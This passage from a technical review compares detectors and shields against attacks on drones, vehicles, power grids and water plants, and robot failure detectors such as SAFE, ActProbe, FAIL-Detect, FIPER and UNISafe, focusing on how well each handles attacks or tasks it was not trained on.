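Training adjusts the monitor to bring ã as close as possible to a, using both attacked and clean steps. On a clean step, the correct output is the received command, so the monitor also learns when to leave the command unchanged.

In the student phase, a second encoder learns to reproduce the teacher's code from the drone's recent history, without the extra information. This history includes the drone's physical states over the last 80 steps and the commands it carried out. This can work because a biased command leaves a trace in the drone's motion. A second monitor learns to make the same corrections as the teacher's monitor, and the controller stays the same. In flight, the student encoder and monitor replace the teacher's.

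Unlike a detector of unsafe states, ASGARD's monitor restores the controller's command without checking whether that command is safe. If a gust pushed the drone into a state that the controller handles badly, even a perfect monitor would pass on the bad command. Because ASGARD raises no alarms, it has no recall or false positive rate. Salehi and Pattabiraman measure completed missions and crashes instead.

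The monitor can repair a command only if the attacker changes it before it reaches the monitor. An attacker who overwrote the monitor's output would bypass the defence. Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that placing the monitor close to the motors leaves less time for such an attack, and they assume that the attacker can't alter the encoder, controller or monitor.

### Training on one command and attacking another

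In the main test, ASGARD completed 94% to 97% of missions when the attacker biased one command, and it never crashed. An undefended controller, without the encoder and monitor, completed 18% to 64%. When the attacker biased all four commands at once, ASGARD completed 67% of missions and crashed in 10%, while the undefended controller crashed every time.

Salehi and Pattabiraman then trained one version of ASGARD only on pitch attacks and another only on gain attacks, and tested each on the three other commands. Because the commands differ in difficulty, the last column of the table gives the share of ASGARD's benefit that remained when the attack was held out. This share is (h − u)/(m − u), where u is the success rate without a defence, m is the rate in the main test and h is the rate on the held-out attack.

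| Trained on | Attacked command | No defence | Main test | Held-out test | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 19% | 94% | 80% | 81% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 61% | 97% | 60% | none |
| Pitch | Gain | 64% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Gain | Pitch | 18% | 95% | 44% | 34% |
| Gain | Roll | 19% | 94% | 81% | 83% |
| Gain | Thrust | 61% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

In four of the six cases, ASGARD kept more than 80% of its benefit. But the pitch-trained version completed no more missions under thrust attacks than the undefended controller, and the gain-trained version kept only a third of its benefit under pitch attacks. Differences of a few points mean little, since Salehi and Pattabiraman don't give the number of test missions.

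Crashes fell more consistently than failed missions. Under pitch attacks, the undefended controller crashed in 69% of missions and the gain-trained version in 10%. The gain-trained version reached its destination in 44% of missions, and in the remaining 46% it neither crashed nor arrived. Its success rate therefore understates its value to an engineer who mainly wants to avoid crashes. Thrust attacks are an exception because they seldom cause crashes. The undefended controller crashed in 3% of those missions and the pitch-trained version in 6%.

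It is somewhat surprising that the monitor worked at all on held-out commands, because the received roll, thrust and gain commands were always correct during training on pitch attacks. The monitor could have learned to copy those three and repair only pitch, in which case it would have passed a biased roll command straight to the motors. But the correct commands depend only on the code l, which the monitor also receives. If it had learned to recompute every command from the code, it could have ignored the received commands, and no bias in them would have affected it as long as the code stayed accurate. The results fit a monitor somewhere between these extremes, although Salehi and Pattabiraman didn't test this explanation.

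A comparison with ARMOR, an earlier defence from the same research group that has a similar encoder and controller but no monitor, suggests that the monitor matters. Trained only on pitch attacks, ARMOR completed 18% of missions under roll attacks, 50% under thrust and 80% under gain. Trained only on gain attacks, it completed 16% under pitch, 14% under roll and 64% under thrust. ASGARD did better in all six cases, by a wide margin for roll. Salehi and Pattabiraman say ASGARD's success rate is roughly two to three times ARMOR's, but the averages in their tables give ratios of about 1.6 and 2.4.

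The size of the bias may explain some of the uneven results. The attacks shifted pitch by up to 4 in either direction, roll by up to 1, thrust by up to 5 and gain by up to 15. Pitch and roll both tilt the drone, yet the gain-trained version completed 44% of missions under pitch attacks and 81% under roll attacks, possibly just because the pitch attacks were stronger. A fairer test would match the attacks by how far they push an undefended drone off course.

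Each of these attacks also adds a bias to a command. The held-out tests bias a different command, but none of the experiments freeze a command at an old value, delay it or swap it with another. In a further test, the bias on roll grew slowly, either continuously or in steps. ASGARD completed every mission, and ARMOR crashed every time. This is good evidence that ASGARD can handle a gradual attack, but the attack was still a bias on roll, a command that the full training covers.

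### ARMOR and false sensor readings

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed for attacks on a drone's sensors, such as false GPS signals and sound that disturbs the gyroscope, which measures the drone's orientation. A teacher encoder produces a code using information about which sensor is under attack and how large the error is. A student encoder learns to produce the same code from the last 200 steps of sensor data. The controller receives only this code, which is meant to describe the drone with as little distortion from false readings as possible.

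Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a controller against an adversary that learns to disturb it. They first tested both defences on attacks against five sensors. They then trained the defences on one sensor and tested them on held-out attacks. The table shows completed missions for the two sensors used in both tests and for two combined attacks.

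| Training | Attacked sensor | ARMOR | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | GPS | 87% | 82% |
| Main test | Gyroscope | 83% | 78% |
| GPS only | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% |
| GPS only | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 0% |
| Gyroscope only | GPS | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope only | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 5% |

The defences differ by only five percentage points on each of these sensors in the main test, but by 60 and 65 points on held-out attacks against the same sensors. The main test alone would have made them look about equally good. RARL also crashed in 60% to 80% of the held-out missions, while ARMOR crashed in at most 10%.

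These tests change both the sensor under attack and the form of the error. The GPS attacks make the reported position drift by up to 20 metres, while the gyroscope attacks make the reported angle oscillate. A drone that has learned to discount a slow drift in one sensor therefore has to cope with a rapid oscillation in another, or the reverse. Compared with the main test, ARMOR lost 23 points on the gyroscope attacks and 17 on the GPS attacks, a substantial loss but far from a collapse. Without a defence, the controller crashed every time under both attacks.

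ARMOR did worse when the accelerometer was also under attack. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the compounding effects of several false readings and call it a limitation. ARMOR may recover partly by comparing sensors with one another, in which case each additional sensor giving false readings leaves less evidence about the drone's true state.

Attacks on commands were even harder for ARMOR to handle than attacks on sensors. Even after Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained it on command attacks, ARMOR completed only 25% of missions under pitch attacks and 23% under roll attacks. It had already trained on this kind of attack, so more varied training data would probably not have solved the problem. ARMOR has nothing between the controller and the motors that could repair a command.

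Like ASGARD, ARMOR has no alarm or fallback policy, and its success rate measures the whole flight system. Its encoder estimates the type of attack under way, but Dash and colleagues don't report how often that estimate is right. A detector of unsafe states could use the encoder's output as its input, which might help it handle false readings, but it would still have to learn which of the drone's true states lead to a crash.

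### Leaving out one attack algorithm at a time

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports recall and false positive rates for a detector of false messages between cars. The cars share what their sensors detect so that each can locate objects hidden from its own view. They exchange feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from laser scans. A malicious car can change these numbers slightly so that another car detects objects that aren't there.

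The detector aligns the two cars' maps and subtracts the received map from the receiving car's own. This mostly cancels out the shared background, and a classifier labels what remains as normal or malicious. During training, an extra term in the objective pulls normal examples together and pushes malicious ones away from them. Hu and colleagues intended this to help detect unfamiliar attacks, since anything outside a compact normal group should look suspicious.

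Hu and colleagues used five methods to produce the malicious maps. FGSM changes every number by the maximum amount Δ, in whichever direction increases the receiving car's error. BIM takes up to 15 such steps while staying within the limit, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. The last method adds random noise. They left out each method in turn and trained the detector on the other four. The table gives recall for the smallest changes, with Δ = 0.10.

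| Attack method | Recall, included in training | Recall, held out |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 56.8% | 28.6% |
| Random noise | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Average | 82.1% | 73.6% |

Recall for FGSM fell by half, although Hu and colleagues describe the overall loss as marginal. Judging from the percentages, the test contained only about 290 malicious maps per method, so the small rise for random noise could easily be chance.

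PGD and BIM are nearly the same algorithm, so leaving out one while training on the other is hardly a held-out test. Still, similar formulas are evidently a poor guide to whether a detector will recognise a new attack. With the formulas and step size that Hu and colleagues used, BIM's first step at Δ = 0.10 is the complete FGSM attack, yet the detector caught every BIM attack and missed most FGSM attacks when it had no examples of them.

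The false positive rate stayed below 1% in every held-out test at this size. When FGSM was the held-out method, precision was 100%, but 71% of the attacks went undetected.

Larger changes were much easier to detect. At Δ = 0.50 and above, the detector caught every PGD, BIM, Carlini–Wagner and FGSM attack, even when it had not trained on that method. The results for Δ = 0.25 are unreliable because the held-out rows are identical to those from the ordinary test and don't match the average printed below them. If the average is correct, recall fell from 97.4% to 92.9%.

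A missed small change may do little harm. Hu and colleagues report the damage to object detection only for changes of 0.25 and 0.50, so it is unclear how serious the missed FGSM attacks were. Their labels record whether someone tampered with a message, not whether the car was in danger. A detector of unsafe states can ignore a harmless disturbance, but it has to flag a dangerous state even if nobody caused it deliberately.

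They also acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector.

### A detector trained against a learning attacker

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train the detector alongside a program that generates new ones. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) tests this on a simulated power grid with ten connection points, called buses. When the grid's frequency deviates by ω, an inverter at each bus adjusts its power by k·ω to counteract the deviation. The attacker can replace the coefficient k at one bus at a time with −1, 0 or 1. A value of −1 makes the inverter amplify the deviation.

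A neural network predicts the grid's next state from the previous five. The detector receives the difference between the prediction and the actual state, and every six steps it either names the attacked bus or reports no attack. Chen and colleagues trained one detector offline on attacks they had constructed. These attacks had random timing and occurred in 16% to 80% of the steps. They trained a second detector against an attacker that learned at the same time. This attacker received a reward for disturbing the frequency and a penalty when the detector named the right bus.

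Over five training runs, the second detector was right 63% to 77% of the time against the attacker from its own training, while the offline detector was right 36% to 61% of the time against the same attackers. The attacks used to train the offline detector were apparently too regular, and it did particularly badly when the attacker changed its behaviour rapidly.

Chen and colleagues then tested a much simpler attack, which sets one bus's coefficient to −1 and leaves it there for the whole run. This should disturb the grid more than any other available attack. The offline detector did better than the second detector at every bus except bus 6, which the learning attacker had often targeted.

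The reward used to train the attacker probably explains this. An attacker that stays on one bus is easy to catch, so it learns to do something else. The detector then trains mostly on evasive attacks and on few of the blunt, damaging kind. Human attackers may still try the blunt kind, especially if they don't know about the detector.

Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Chen and colleagues trained a third detector against a learning attacker, starting from the offline detector's parameters. On the sustained attack, it did at least as well as the offline detector. Against the new attackers, it was right 33% to 46% of the time, compared with 12% to 33% for the offline detector.

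Those accuracies are lower than the second detector's 63% to 77%, but they were measured against different attackers. The new attackers had learned gentler attacks that were harder to detect, and they caused about half as much disturbance, with scores of 18 to 22 instead of 34 to 52. Protection can therefore improve even when a detector's accuracy falls against an attacker that adapts.

Each inverter in this grid follows a fixed formula rather than a learned controller, and reinforcement learning trains only the attacker and the detector. The labels identify tampering at a particular bus, not states that lead to a blackout. The result is still relevant to a robot's shield. Engineers who retrain a detector on failures of the shielded robot should keep the original attacks in the training data, because otherwise the shield may protect better against subtle attacks but worse against simple shoves.

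### Altered control code and attacks on a water plant

An older study from Singapore, *Learning from Mutants* (2018), changed the point where the attack enters the system. Using a simulator of a small but fully operational water treatment plant, Chen, Poskitt and Sun made small random changes to its control programs, such as replacing "and" with "or", and recorded the water levels in five tanks. They then trained a classifier on pairs of readings taken 250 milliseconds apart.

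Many of the altered programs behaved normally most of the time, so labelling all their data abnormal would have been wrong. For each pair of readings, Chen and colleagues restarted the original program from the first reading. They labelled the pair abnormal if the program reached a different second reading, and discarded the pair otherwise. The classifier therefore learned to recognise water levels that the original program would not have produced. These levels are not necessarily dangerous, since a tank can fill in an unusual way without overflowing.

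In a test on pairs held back from training, the classifier flagged 82.8% of the abnormal pairs and 0.7% of the normal ones. The simulator records a reading every 5 milliseconds, so raising an alarm for every flagged pair would produce about 86 false alarms a minute. Chen and colleagues instead counted an attack as detected if the classifier flagged more than 85% of the pairs recorded after the attack began.

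The classifier was much more accurate when its training data was more varied. It labelled 63% of the test pairs correctly when trained on 300 altered programs, only 23 of which had any physical effect. It labelled 90% correctly when trained on 500 programs, 62 of which had a physical effect, and adding more programs hardly helped.

The held-out attacks came from a benchmark for the real plant. They changed messages on the network, either falsifying a sensor reading or switching a valve or pump directly. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 that the simulator could support. The classifier detected 13 at once. In the other two, a false water level changed by only 1 millimetre a second, and the classifier initially flagged 57% and 63% of the pairs. Once the false level caused a valve or pump to switch, the classifier flagged more than 99%.

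The classifier did worse on a kind of attack it had trained on, detecting only 32 of 40 new changes that Chen and colleagues made to the control code. The other eight produced water levels very similar to normal ones. Detection depended more on how much an attack changed the water levels than on whether the classifier had trained on that kind of attack.

When the attacker in this experiment falsified a sensor reading, only the control program received the false value, while the classifier still received the true water level. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can recognise the physical effects of a new attack, but not whether it can cope with false input. The code changes were also random, and an intelligent attacker might choose less conspicuous ones.

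*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included the same three researchers, describes Evo-Defender, which searches for varied attacks and updates the detector with the data it misclassifies. The updates also use stored examples, which should help the detector retain what it learned earlier. Evo-Defender identified 89 of 103 test attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a real robotic arm, or 86% on both. On unseen attack scenarios, it performed up to 2.7 times as well as the best existing detectors. These results are encouraging for repeated retraining, but the power-grid results show why the tests should also include attacks that the search isn't designed to find.

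### Which differences the detectors tolerated

The defences worked best against new attacks whose effects were large enough to stand out from normal behaviour. The water-plant classifier, trained on attacks that altered code, still worked on attacks that altered network messages because both made the water levels behave strangely. CP-Guard+ still worked against a new attack algorithm when the changes were large. ASGARD still worked on roll and gain attacks after training on pitch attacks, and on roll and thrust attacks after training on gain attacks.

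The defences worked poorly against small changes made by an unfamiliar algorithm, and against simple attacks that a learning attacker had abandoned. ASGARD's failures show that transfer can also depend on which attack is used for training and which for testing. Training on gain attacks gave almost full protection against thrust attacks, while training on pitch attacks gave none. Engineers would have struggled to predict this from a description of the commands, so they need to test each combination separately.

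The worst result matters as well as the average, because an attacker can choose the kind of attack. ASGARD completed an average of 77% of missions after training on pitch attacks and 74% after training on gain attacks. An attacker who knew its weaknesses would choose a thrust attack in the first case, reducing success to 60%, and a pitch attack in the second, reducing it to 44%.

For the humanoid, these results give some support to the idea that a detector trained on shoves could also recognise falls caused by corrupted motor commands. The alarm might still come too late, because a slow attack may have little visible effect until the robot is unstable. The evidence is much weaker for false sensor readings. ARMOR kept most of its success when the attack moved to another sensor, but it had already trained on one kind of false reading. A detector trained only on shoves would have seen only accurate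 readings, so it would not have learned to recognise false ones.

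## Experiments that leave out a task or a hazard

Unfamiliar failures can also occur without an attack, when the robot has a new task or encounters a new hazard. Researchers have studied this mainly with robot arms that fold towels, stack blocks or put lids on pots. Most of the controllers learned by imitation, copying recorded human demonstrations, rather than by reinforcement learning. A failure usually means that the robot didn't finish the task in time, not that it broke a safety rule. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a detector for the humanoid, but the experiments test whether signs of failure learned on some tasks carry over to others.

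### Internal features of a robot model

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction such as "close the drawer", and output the robot's next actions. These models can attempt tasks they weren't trained on, but their success rate then drops from 80–90% to 30–60%. Engineers can't collect failures for every possible instruction, so Gu and colleagues trained one detector for all tasks.

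The detector's input is the model's internal features, a vector e from the network's last layer, just before the network converts it into an action. In the simpler version, a small network g turns each vector into a number, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The detector adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training pushes this score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. Every step of a failed run counts as a failure, including those before anything went wrong, as with the labels of Xiong and colleagues. A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps.

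Gu and colleagues held out three of the ten simulated tasks in LIBERO-10. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, they held out one of the four usable tasks for each of its two robots. On a real robot arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and held out three of the tasks. They repeated every experiment with different held-out tasks. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones, where guessing gives 50%.

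| Robot model and test | Sum, seen tasks | Sum, unseen tasks | LSTM, seen tasks | LSTM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7% | 73.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 86.8% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 58.7% |

On unseen tasks, the summing version lost about three points on average in simulation and 23 points on the real robot. In simulation, it kept about nine tenths of its advantage over guessing (50%), but on the real robot it kept less than two fifths.

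How the robots failed probably explains much of this difference. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, the arm usually became unstable and moved out of the camera's view, whatever the task. The features from these runs clustered in what Gu and colleagues call a "failure zone". The real-world tasks ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, and their features showed no such cluster. Gu and colleagues suggest that these more varied failures had no common meaning. This fits the argument about the humanoid's forward lean, that a detector can recognise a new failure if it resembles the old ones.

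Test design can make such a detector look much better than it is. The LIBERO simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector that only counted steps would get a perfect score. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. The humanoid simulation, by contrast, stops at the first fall, so a detector given the elapsed time could learn that late steps are usually safe.

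The AUROC also doesn't reveal a problem with the alarm threshold. Gu and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the threshold from successful runs of the seen tasks, so that false alarms would stay below a chosen rate. The method relies on new runs resembling those used to set the threshold, and runs of a new task may not. On unseen tasks, the false positive rate was close to the chosen rate in two of the five tests and higher in the other three.

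### Emitted actions alone

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that a model's internal features are a poor input for unfamiliar tasks. These features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a small detector may learn what failure looks like only in particular scenes. Engineers also can't read internal features from a closed-source model. ActProbe instead uses two numbers calculated from the actions the model outputs.

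A typical model plans a chunk of H actions, carries out the first s, and then plans again. Two consecutive chunks therefore overlap for H − s steps. With chunks of 16 actions and a new plan after every 8, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. The temporal consistency error is the average squared difference between them:

TCEₜ = (1/((H − s)·D)) · Σᵢ ‖aₜ₊ᵢ(old) − aₜ₊ᵢ(new)‖²,

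where D is the number of variables in one action. A large error means that the model keeps revising its plan. The second number is the overall size of the current chunk, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Oversized corrections often come before a failure.

An LSTM starts from an encoding of the written instruction and receives both numbers and the elapsed time at each new chunk. Like SAFE, it learns from successful and failed runs. Huang and colleagues compared the detectors using only the first quarter of each run, when an alarm would be most useful. They held out three tasks from LIBERO and seven from RoboCasa, a simulator of household chores. The table compares ActProbe with the summing version of SAFE.

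| Robot model and simulator | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 80.1% | 71.4% | 77.3% | 58.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.3% | 73.8% | 80.9% | 67.9% |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 70.0% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Average | 76.0% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 64.8% |

The two detectors perform about equally well on tasks they were trained on. On unseen tasks, SAFE's score drops by almost 12 percentage points and ActProbe's by only 2, which puts ActProbe 9.0 points ahead. This is good evidence for Huang and colleagues' criticism, and so is their experiment that added the position and velocity of the robot's hand to ActProbe's input. The addition changed scores on seen tasks by at most three points, but on unseen tasks it lowered the score for OpenVLA from 73.0% to 62.6% and for GR00T from 73.3% to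 68.9%.

On unseen tasks, however, STAC-Single is a stronger rival to ActProbe than SAFE is. This simpler method, which also measures disagreement between overlapping chunks, averaged 68.3% on the three settings where it applies, compared with 63.8% for SAFE and 73.8% for ActProbe. Nearly half of ActProbe's lead over SAFE could therefore come from using actions as the input, and the rest from training on labelled runs.

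Differences in run length may also raise the early scores. If a failed LIBERO run lasts longer than a successful one, its first quarter contains more steps. ActProbe could benefit from this difference because it receives the elapsed time, and SAFE could too because its sum grows with every step. Huang and colleagues don't describe a correction like the one Gu and colleagues made.

ActProbe also depends heavily on the written instruction. On coffee-machine tasks, it scored 82.3% with the correct instruction, 40.0% with an instruction from an unrelated kind of task, and 62.8% when Huang and colleagues trained it without instructions. The detector could therefore err on a new task with an unusual description, even if the robot fails in a familiar way.

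The results on a real robot were much less encouraging than those in simulation. Huang and colleagues ran GR00T on a humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton, with 12 runs per task. They applied the detectors to the recorded runs, using thresholds from simulation. A detector was right if it fired during a failed run or never fired during a successful one. ActProbe was right in 11 of the 24 runs, SAFE in 5 and STAC-Single in 1.

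ActProbe was right in fewer than 12 of the 24 runs on the new robot. A detector that always fired would have been right in every failed run, and one that never fired would have been right in every successful run, so one of the two would have been right in at least 12. Huang and colleagues count the result as successful transfer because ActProbe beat the other detectors. ActProbe may still have ranked the runs sensibly, but its threshold was useless on the new robot.

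Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe while training GR00T by reinforcement learning, to cut short runs that would probably fail. This reduced the number of interactions needed to reach the same success rate by a factor of 2.9. They retrained the detector from scratch after every update of the controller and kept 200 older runs in its training data, so that it still had enough failures to learn from as the controller improved. A shield for a controller that is still learning would probably need to be retrained in a similar way.

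### Detectors trained only on successes

One way to prepare for unknown failures is to train a detector without any examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single robot that failed in at least six ways when putting a square nut on a peg. It dropped the nut early or late, didn't pick it up, or left it tilted on the peg in one of three positions. A classifier trained on some of these failures might miss the others. The paper's system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and treats anything sufficiently unfamiliar as a failure, much like the 2022 detector of false sensor readings.

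Its best novelty score, logpZO, comes from a network f that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard normal distribution. For a new observation O, the detector computes

Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖².

If O resembles the training data, Z should look like ordinary noise and have a moderate squared length. The network tends to map unfamiliar observations much further from zero, because it was not trained on anything like them.

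Another score, random network distillation, uses two networks. One has fixed random parameters, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

For either score, FAIL-Detect sets a separate threshold for each moment of the run, equal to the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a safety band. A score that is normal while the robot is gripping an object might be suspicious while its hand is empty.

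Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with and without moving the camera by 10 centimetres during the run, and on two real tasks, in which two robot arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill. The altered versions of the real tasks began with a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or with a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best-performing score in each test, whereas an engineer would have to choose a score beforehand.

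The altered real tasks caused many false alarms. When Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using the ordinary versions, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. They note that the robots were often slow or jerky even when they succeeded, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. Setting the thresholds using successful runs from the altered versions helped, but an engineer can collect such runs only once the new situation is known.

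### Requiring two warning signs

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to separate harmless novelty from failure. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the controller's choice of action is also uncertain. It detects unfamiliar observations by applying random network distillation to the controller's internal encoding of the images.

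To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks from the controller for the same observation. If there is an obstacle ahead, half of the chunks may go left and half right, so their variance is large even though each is a sensible plan. FIPER therefore uses entropy, which is low when the chunks fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. It adds up both scores over recent steps, so one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

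Römer and colleagues tested the detectors on the same runs of five tasks, three simulated and two real. They created new situations by changing, for example, the size of blocks or the starting position of a chair. The table gives the averages over the five tasks, with each detector using its best threshold type and time window.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO from FAIL-Detect | 55% | 16% |
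| FIPER, unfamiliar observations only | 89% | 55% |
| FIPER, uncertain actions only | 92% | 44% |
| FIPER, both required | 92% | 35% |

FIPER caught far more failures than logpZO but also raised more than twice as many false alarms. The fairest comparison uses a stricter type of threshold for FIPER, which lowered its false positive rate to 16%, the same as logpZO's. FIPER's recall was still 72%, clearly better than logpZO's.

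If 2% of runs failed, only about 5% of the alarms from a detector with 92% recall and a 35% false positive rate would be correct.

On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for failures in familiar situations than for successes in altered ones, as they should be. But FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so it can also miss failures in which the controller is wrong but shows little uncertainty. On a task of pushing blocks into boxes, FIPER missed a quarter of the failures and still flagged 43% of the successes.

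One of the real tasks shows why some hazards are hard to recognise in advance. The robot had to lay a rope in the shape of a pretzel, and Römer and colleagues sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The change wasn't visible in the first camera image, and the rope sprang back only after the robot had put down one end. A slippery floor would be a similar problem for the humanoid.

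### How much failure data helps

SAFE and FAIL-Detect were evaluated on different tests, so their published scores aren't comparable. Gu and colleagues did run FAIL-Detect's logpZO alongside SAFE. On unseen simulated tasks, logpZO averaged 71.0% and SAFE 78.0%. On the real robot, logpZO scored 52.2% and SAFE 64.2%. But they modified logpZO to also learn from failures, by training a second network on failed runs and subtracting its score. The comparison therefore shows that SAFE used the same failures better, but it doesn't show that failure data is necessary.

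Huang and colleagues ran logpZO using only successes, but on action sequences instead of the observations that FAIL-Detect uses. It averaged 60.9% on unseen tasks, below SAFE's 64.8% and well below ActProbe's 73.8%. Their version of FIPER did much better, scoring 71.0% on unseen RoboCasa tasks with π0.5. That equaled SAFE's score and was one to three points below ActProbe's, depending on which of their ActProbe experiments is used for the comparison.

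This is a single setting, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which gave the novelty detectors the most trouble. Still, training on failure data seems to give a modest advantage on unseen tasks, smaller than the effect of choosing a good input. FIPER is also less practical because it needs many action chunks at every decision, while ActProbe uses the one chunk that the model produces anyway.

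### A hazard missing from a world model

A new hazard can be a problem even for a method that predicts the future instead of comparing a run with past runs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies safety filters based on a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. The model compresses camera images into a code z and predicts the next code z′ from z and an action. A classifier gives each code a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures the classifier has learned to recognise.

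The filter then estimates a safety value from predicted futures alone:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}.

With γ close to 1, V is roughly the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes the best action at every step. A negative value marks a state as unrecoverable. If the controller's next action leads to a value near or below zero, a fallback policy takes over and picks the action with the highest predicted value.

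Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contains no run in which the car enters the rectangle. When the world model predicts a path into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps to a safe place outside it, so the filter rates the path as safe.

The maximum in the formula makes this error more dangerous because it favours the action with the best predicted outcome, and an escape that the model wrongly predicts looks like a very good outcome. The fallback policy may therefore choose an action because the model is wrong about it. This can also happen near a known hazard if the training data contains few examples of what the car does there.

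Checking whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar wouldn't solve the problem, because the car looks perfectly normal after the jump. Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, checks the step that led there. It trains several additional networks to predict the next code, each with different initial parameters. They tend to agree about steps that are common in the training data and disagree about steps that are absent from it. The disagreement is

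u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where each prediction is a probability distribution and H is an entropy that measures how spread out it is. Suppose a block slides an unpredictable distance when the robot pushes it. If all the networks have learned this, they make the same broad prediction, and u is zero. If they have no relevant data, each may make a narrow prediction in a different place. The average is then much broader than any one of them, so u is large. The measure is meant to respond to missing knowledge and not to ordinary randomness.

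UNISafe treats strong disagreement as a second kind of failure. It replaces the margin with

min{ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u)},

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ sets the scale. This is the same use of a minimum as in Xiong and colleagues' specifications. A state counts as safe only if it isn't a known failure and the networks also agree on how the robot gets there. Because the filter computes V from this new margin, the fallback policy starts steering away several steps before the predictions become unreliable.

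### How well the combined filter worked

In a numerical test, Seo and colleagues used a car with a single hazard, an area more than 0.6 units from the centre line. None of the 1,000 training runs entered it. UNISafe flagged 95% of the unsafe states, with a false positive rate of 7%. (Seo and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class, so the two rates are swapped here.) A novelty score based only on the state flagged 56% of the unsafe states.

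The result depended strongly on the disagreement limit ε, which Seo and colleagues set using separate recorded runs. Raising it by 0.3 reduced recall to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 increased the false positive rate to 15%.

This test suits a novelty detector unusually well. The training runs covered the safe area and stayed out of the dangerous one, so the unfamiliar area was almost the same as the dangerous area. If the runs had also missed a harmless part of the road, UNISafe would probably have kept the car out of that part too.

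The second simulation is closer to the humanoid because its controller learned by reinforcement learning. A robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 runs and tested them from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
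| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Novelty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Detecting known failures and detecting novelty each reduced failures by about the same amount, and doing both reduced them considerably further. With both signals, UNISafe also intervened far more often and left more runs unfinished. A variant that didn't separate missing knowledge from randomness had an even lower failure rate, 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished. The experiment supports combining the two signals. It doesn't show how well the combination handles an entirely new hazard, because the training data contained both safe and unsafe runs and Seo and colleagues didn't deliberately leave out any kind of failure.

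Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which has to take a block from a wooden tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 150 runs of random movements without contact, and 90 failures, which are a small sample of the ways a tower can fall. When they replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that used only known failures. Replayed actions don't change in response to the filter's corrections, so a collapse could be harder to prevent when a person or a controller keeps trying to pull out the block.

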